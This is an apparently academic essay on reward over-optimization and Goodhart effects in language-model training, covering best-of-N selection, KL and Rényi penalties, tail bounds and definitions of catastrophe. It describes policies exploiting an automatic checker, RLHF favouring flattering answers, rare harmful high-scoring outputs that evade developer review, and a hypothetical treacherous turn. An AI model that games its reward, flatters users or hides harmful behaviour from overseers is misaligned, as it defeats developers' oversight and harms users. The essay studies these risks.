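Several studies from the autumn of 2026 found over-optimization without adding an artificial heavy tail to the reward. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested best-of-N selection with three language models and an unmodified open reward model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

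Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the samples, so raising the rewards to the eighth power would not have changed the result. The fall in accuracy must come from incorrect answers among the top-ranked samples, whatever the size of their scores. Gui and colleagues therefore test for this kind of failure with a statistic that stays the same under any transformation that preserves the ranking. Such a transformation can completely change a plot of raw proxy rewards, like the one Zhang and colleagues use to show heavier tails, even though best-of-N would choose the same responses.

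*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer, and some accepted answers are exploits. In one series with plain gradient descent, the share of exploits climbed from 5% to 100% and accuracy fell from 93% to zero. Policies trained separately for each prompt stayed below the base model's exploit rate throughout. The formula for the optimal policy also treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't account for exploits spreading from one prompt to others through a shared network.

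In a setting where training was already reducing exploitation, raising the KL penalty's coefficient β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 98% to 82%, averaged over 10 runs. A Rényi penalty that keeps the gold reward stable could have the same drawback, so a fair test would compare the best gold reward each penalty can reach, with β tuned separately for each.

Unmodified rewards don't always lead to a collapse. Aouad and colleagues derived a scaling law from normally distributed rewards, and it fit the gains from both best-of-N and exponential tilting, even when they added noise to the preference labels.

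A few overrated outputs can still cause problems outside the range that such experiments cover. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that occasionally produces bad outputs, all of which the judge overrates by the same amount. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, with a true reward 1 point below the others and a judge's score 2 points above them. The judge's mean squared error is then only 0.009, but at β = 0.29 half the optimal policy's outputs are bad. In their experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, correcting the judge with expert labels on the original model's outputs did not fix the problem, because those samples rarely included the overrated outputs. The problem was reduced by using labels on samples chosen to cover the outputs that training might favor.

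## Does zero true gain support a claim of catastrophe?

Kwa and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic when the optimized policy has no more true utility than the reference policy. Many people would reserve the word for outcomes far worse than the reference policy. We can extend the theorems to cover such outcomes, but only by adding assumptions about how bad the worst outputs are and whether the proxy rates them highly.

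### The dispute over the word

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* liked the mathematics but objected to the word "catastrophic". The commenter argued that ending up where we started isn't very bad, since the only loss would be the resources used for optimization, and that an AI company might even read the theorems as proof that its training does no harm in the worst case.

The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network that loses its skill at one task while training on another. Such a network still does about as well as chance on the first task. They also argued that the starting point can itself be bad. If a company's alignment techniques add no utility, its model is only as well aligned as before, so the techniques have failed. They suggested that, for a superintelligent system, we might think of the starting distribution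 as irreversibly putting the world into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

The comparison with forgetting only explains the word "catastrophic". The claim about harm comes from the argument about superintelligence, which depends entirely on what π0 would do.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) provides a way to state the disagreement. Its *baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys an agent, and an agent is harmful only if it does worse than that. Even a robot that knocks over a vase does worse, so the paper measures the size of the harm using an *orthogonal value*. This is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which each new state of the world is picked uniformly at random. The orthogonal value is typically far below the baseline, because past human activity has improved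 the world and because human preferences evolved to suit it. An agent is more catastrophic the more of the gap between the two values it erases.

Zero true gain means that deploying the trained model is as good as deploying π0, which could be better or worse than deploying nothing, so it doesn't determine where a policy falls on this scale. The random world in the reply is close to the orthogonal value. But a language model trained on human text is a poor match for that world, because the model's outputs contain a lot of information about what people want.

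An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), distinguishes random behavior from random goals. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary goal could rearrange the whole world. Matching π0 would therefore be a catastrophe mainly if π0 were already a capable system with bad goals, which could happen if developers used a previously trained agent as the reference for further training.

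The company in the commenter's example would still be wrong to feel reassured, because for light-tailed V, the result of Kwa and colleagues limits how far the average of V can rise but not how far it can fall. The result also describes only some of the policies with high proxy reward.

### What the guarantee against harm assumes

Selecting outputs with high U never lowers the average of V if the errors are independent of V. The proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* compares outputs with the same error, and because of independence, fixing the error doesn't change the distribution of V.

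The paper's stated reason for not studying losses is that it was meant to model *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure also selects for noise. *Extremal* Goodhart, in which optimizing hard for one goal becomes bad for another, was considered more important overall, but modeling it would have required an assumption about how error depends on value, and no simple one was found.

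Critics consider independence the least plausible premise. One reviewer gives the example of smiling faces, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. The article advises developers to make sure that errors are light-tailed, or else to have a reason why the training process or the dependence works in their favor. Without independence, light tails guarantee nothing, so only the second half of this advice is left, which another commenter called almost no advice at all. One author agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results under much weaker ones.

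Selection can make V arbitrarily bad even when the proxy is unbiased. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a case where this happens with errors that average zero at every value of V and are equally likely to be positive or negative.

We can do the same with light tails. Let V be standard normal. If V is positive, the error is zero. If V is negative, the error is 3|V| or −3|V| with equal probability. Half of the outputs with negative V then have a proxy reward of 2|V|. An output therefore scores above 6 if V is above 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or if V is below −3 and the error is positive, which has a probability of about one in 1,500. Outputs that score above 6 have an average V of about −3.3. Under a KL penalty, the true gain is −1.1 at β = 1 and −4.0 at β = 1/2, and it approaches −2/β as β shrinks.

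This loss is unbounded, even though the proxy is unbiased and both V and X have tails lighter than exponential. But selection causes no loss when the errors are independent and heavy-tailed. So we can't determine from the error's tail alone whether optimization does harm.

### How far a KL budget lets true utility fall

To bound a fall in V, we can apply the earlier bound for a KL budget to −V. For any policy within ε nats of π0 and any positive θ, the average of V falls by at most

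(K_V(−θ) + ε)/θ.

The maximum fall is finite only if K_V is finite at some negative value, so V's lower tail must be light. For a standard normal V, the best choice of θ gives √(2ε), or 0.14 points at ε = 0.01 nats.

If the lower tail is heavy, Theorem 1 applies to −V, so some policies have an arbitrarily large expected loss at almost no divergence. This is possible because KL divergence allows enormous increases in the probability of rare events. The table shows the highest probability a policy can give an event under each of three KL budgets.

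| Probability under π0 | 0.01 nats | 1 nat | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 in 640 | 9.5% | 76% |
| One in a trillion (10⁻¹²) | 1 in 1,900 | 4.3% | 39% |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 1 in 4,600 | 2.0% | 19% |

A KL budget of 0.01 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-trillion event about 500 million times as likely. Lowering the event's original probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴ only roughly halves the highest probability the policy can give it.

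Suppose disasters with severity above t have probability t^(−3) under π0. Disasters above 10,000 then have a probability of one in a trillion and an average severity of 15,000. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats is enough to raise their probability to 1 in 1,900, which lowers the average of V by about 8 points. The same divergence can instead raise the probability of disasters above 100 million from 10⁻²⁴ to 1 in 4,600, which lowers the average by about 33,000 points.

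*EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) finds, as Kruse and colleagues did, that a KL ball can contain a model with an infinite expected loss. It also shows that a stricter divergence limits how much heavier the tail can get. If the divergence grows like the power p of the factor by which a probability changes, and losses have a power-law tail with index k, the ball contains models with an index arbitrarily close to k(p − 1)/p. For chi-squared, p is 2, so an index of 3 can fall almost to 1.5. The expected loss is still finite, but the variance of the loss can be infinite. With a chi-squared budget of 0.01, a one-in-a-trillion event could become at most about a one-in-10-million event.

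*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL constraint does not reliably control an advanced agent if the reference policy π0 is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. The table suggests one way this could happen. A trusted person might never take a certain harmful action, but a model that predicts the person may be unable to rule it out, and so give it a probability of one in a trillion. A policy within 0.01 nats of the person could never take the action, but one within 0.01 nats of the model could take it once in 1,900 attempts. Although Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to fail exactly as their theory describes, they fine-tuned a language model and found evidence that the problem is plausible in practice.

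### Harmful outputs must also score well

These calculations show which policies a KL budget allows. Training pushes the model toward a harmful one only if the harmful outputs have high proxy rewards.

A disaster may have no effect on the proxy score. V is then very negative while U is ordinary, so the error is huge. Exponential tilting depends only on U, so it treats this output like any other with an ordinary score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang think it may be common for the goal and the error to have long tails while the proxy has no long upper tail. The error's upper tail is then essentially the goal's lower tail reversed, and a heavy-tailed error of this kind does not push an optimizer toward disasters.

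For the policies in the proof of Theorem 1, we can calculate how much harm has to accompany a high score. They give outputs scoring above t a total probability of c/t, so they change the average of V by about

(c/t) × E_π0[V | U > t].

As t grows, the loss disappears if the harm among these outputs grows more slowly than t, but persists if the harm grows in proportion to t. For example, suppose V is −2u for every output with a high score u, so the error is 3u. Each point of proxy reward gained from these outputs then lowers true utility by two points, however small the divergence. If the harm grows faster than the score, the expected loss can go to infinity.

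To explain why high scores and great harm would occur together, Kwa and colleagues point to a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people value many features of the world, all of which use the same limited resources. If the proxy includes only some of the features, an optimizer takes resources away from the rest. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds this result unsurprising because the model assumes that nobody can improve one feature without making others worse, which rules out gains in efficiency. In the same model, designers who optimize gradually and keep changing which features they target can reach a fairly good outcome.

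A disaster can dominate the optimal policy even if the proxy isn't heavy-tailed. At β = 0.1, an event with probability one in a trillion under π0 gets most of the optimal policy's probability once its reward is 2.8 points above that of ordinary outputs, provided that ordinary rewards vary little. This threshold doesn't depend on how harmful the event is. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the reward as a weighted average of an output's true acceptability and a spurious component, and gives an example with two points in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seems predictive in training.

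### Infinite, strong, weak and benign effects

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier example, the goal is never positive, and its negative is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The error's tail is thickest for the worst outputs, and selection drives the average goal to minus infinity.

The average goal falls very slowly as the error threshold m rises. When the goal is −h, the error's density falls like x^(−4 − 1/(1+h)), so the probability of an error above m is roughly proportional to m^(−3 − 1/(1+h)). Multiplying this by the goal's density, e^(−h), gives a product that is largest when 1 + h = √(log m). At a threshold a million times the error's standard deviation, the average goal is between −3 and −4, compared with −1 before selection. At a trillion times, it is about −5. The goal's lower tail is also only exponential, so a policy within 1 nat of π0 can lower the average goal by at most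 2.1 points.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, an effect the measure underestimates. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, which is 98% below the best available true score of 56,539. The paper gives no average true score, so we can't tell whether the selected version is worse than one chosen at random.

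Majka and El-Mhamdi classify outcomes by what happens to the goal as the score threshold rises.

| Outcome | Average goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Goes to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Independent error with a much lighter tail than the goal |
| Benign | Goes to its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy goes to zero | Jointly normal goal and error, with the goal varying more |
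| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal with independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Goes to its minimum | Exponential goal with Pareto errors that tend to be larger when the goal is low |

The classification compares the goal with its maximum and minimum, so it doesn't show whether optimization made things worse. In the earlier example where only outputs with V between −2 and −1 had noise, the true gain approached −1, but the effect counts as weak because V has no minimum. In the example of a strong effect, V averages 1 before optimization and can't go below 0, so the loss is at most 1.

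The two papers also use "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use it when the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In one of their examples, the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is an independent power law. The average goal rises, falls sharply and then returns to its value without optimization. They call this strong, but it is weak under the later classification.

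### Would developers notice?

A policy from the proof of Theorem 1 behaves like π0 almost all the time. If it produces an extreme output once in 100,000 responses, someone who reads 10,000 responses has about a 10% chance of seeing one.

The online post about this result changed its description of such a policy from "impossible" to "difficult" to tell apart from π0, after a commenter argued that the policy's extreme outputs would stand out in training. The commenter allowed one exception, a model that works out the reward function and then produces high-scoring outputs it has never tried, but considered this much more speculative.

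The commenter's argument is convincing for rewards in the millions but weaker when harmful outputs have unremarkable scores. Suppose rewards are normally distributed under π0 and training moves the policy by 20 nats. The average reward rises by 6.3 standard deviations, and any output with this new average reward becomes about 500 million times as likely. A harmful output with that reward that π0 produced once in a trillion responses now appears about once in 2,000. Because its reward is typical for the trained policy, developers would have to examine the outputs themselves to find it.

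According to the post, Theorem 1 also does not describe a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system behaves well until it has a good chance of acting successfully against its developers. A system that occasionally attempted a coup would need to understand its situation and have a goal that the coup served. It would also choose how often to try based on its chance of success. The rare outputs in Theorem 1 require no such understanding or goal, and their frequency depends only on the tradeoff between reward and KL divergence.

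### What the tail theorems add to the case for catastrophic risk

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that there is a risk of catastrophe without relying on heavy tails. In its model, the true reward always lies between −1 and 1, and the agent maximizes a proxy that contains limited information about that reward. The paper proves that, under its conditions, a capable enough agent with virtually any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. It also finds that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

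Developers use a KL penalty, which the agent in this model lacks, but the tail theorems weaken this as a reason for optimism. If the proxy is heavy-tailed, a penalty can't keep the proxy's average finite, and if possible harms are heavy-tailed, limiting KL divergence doesn't bound the expected loss. Kwa and colleagues conclude more modestly from their results that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so far.

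But an argument for catastrophe needs a reason to expect the highest-scoring outputs to be harmful, and the theorems don't provide one. Evidence that reward models are light-tailed doesn't refute such an argument, since optimizing the unbiased proxy described above caused unlimited harm despite light tails. The danger depends more on the lower tail of V and the true value of the highest-scoring outputs than on the tail of the error.

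Both depend on what the system can do. A chatbot's worst answer to a homework question does limited damage, so V has a floor and a small KL budget limits the expected loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its worst outcomes are far more harmful, and a proxy that counts outages and passed tests could give some of them a high score.
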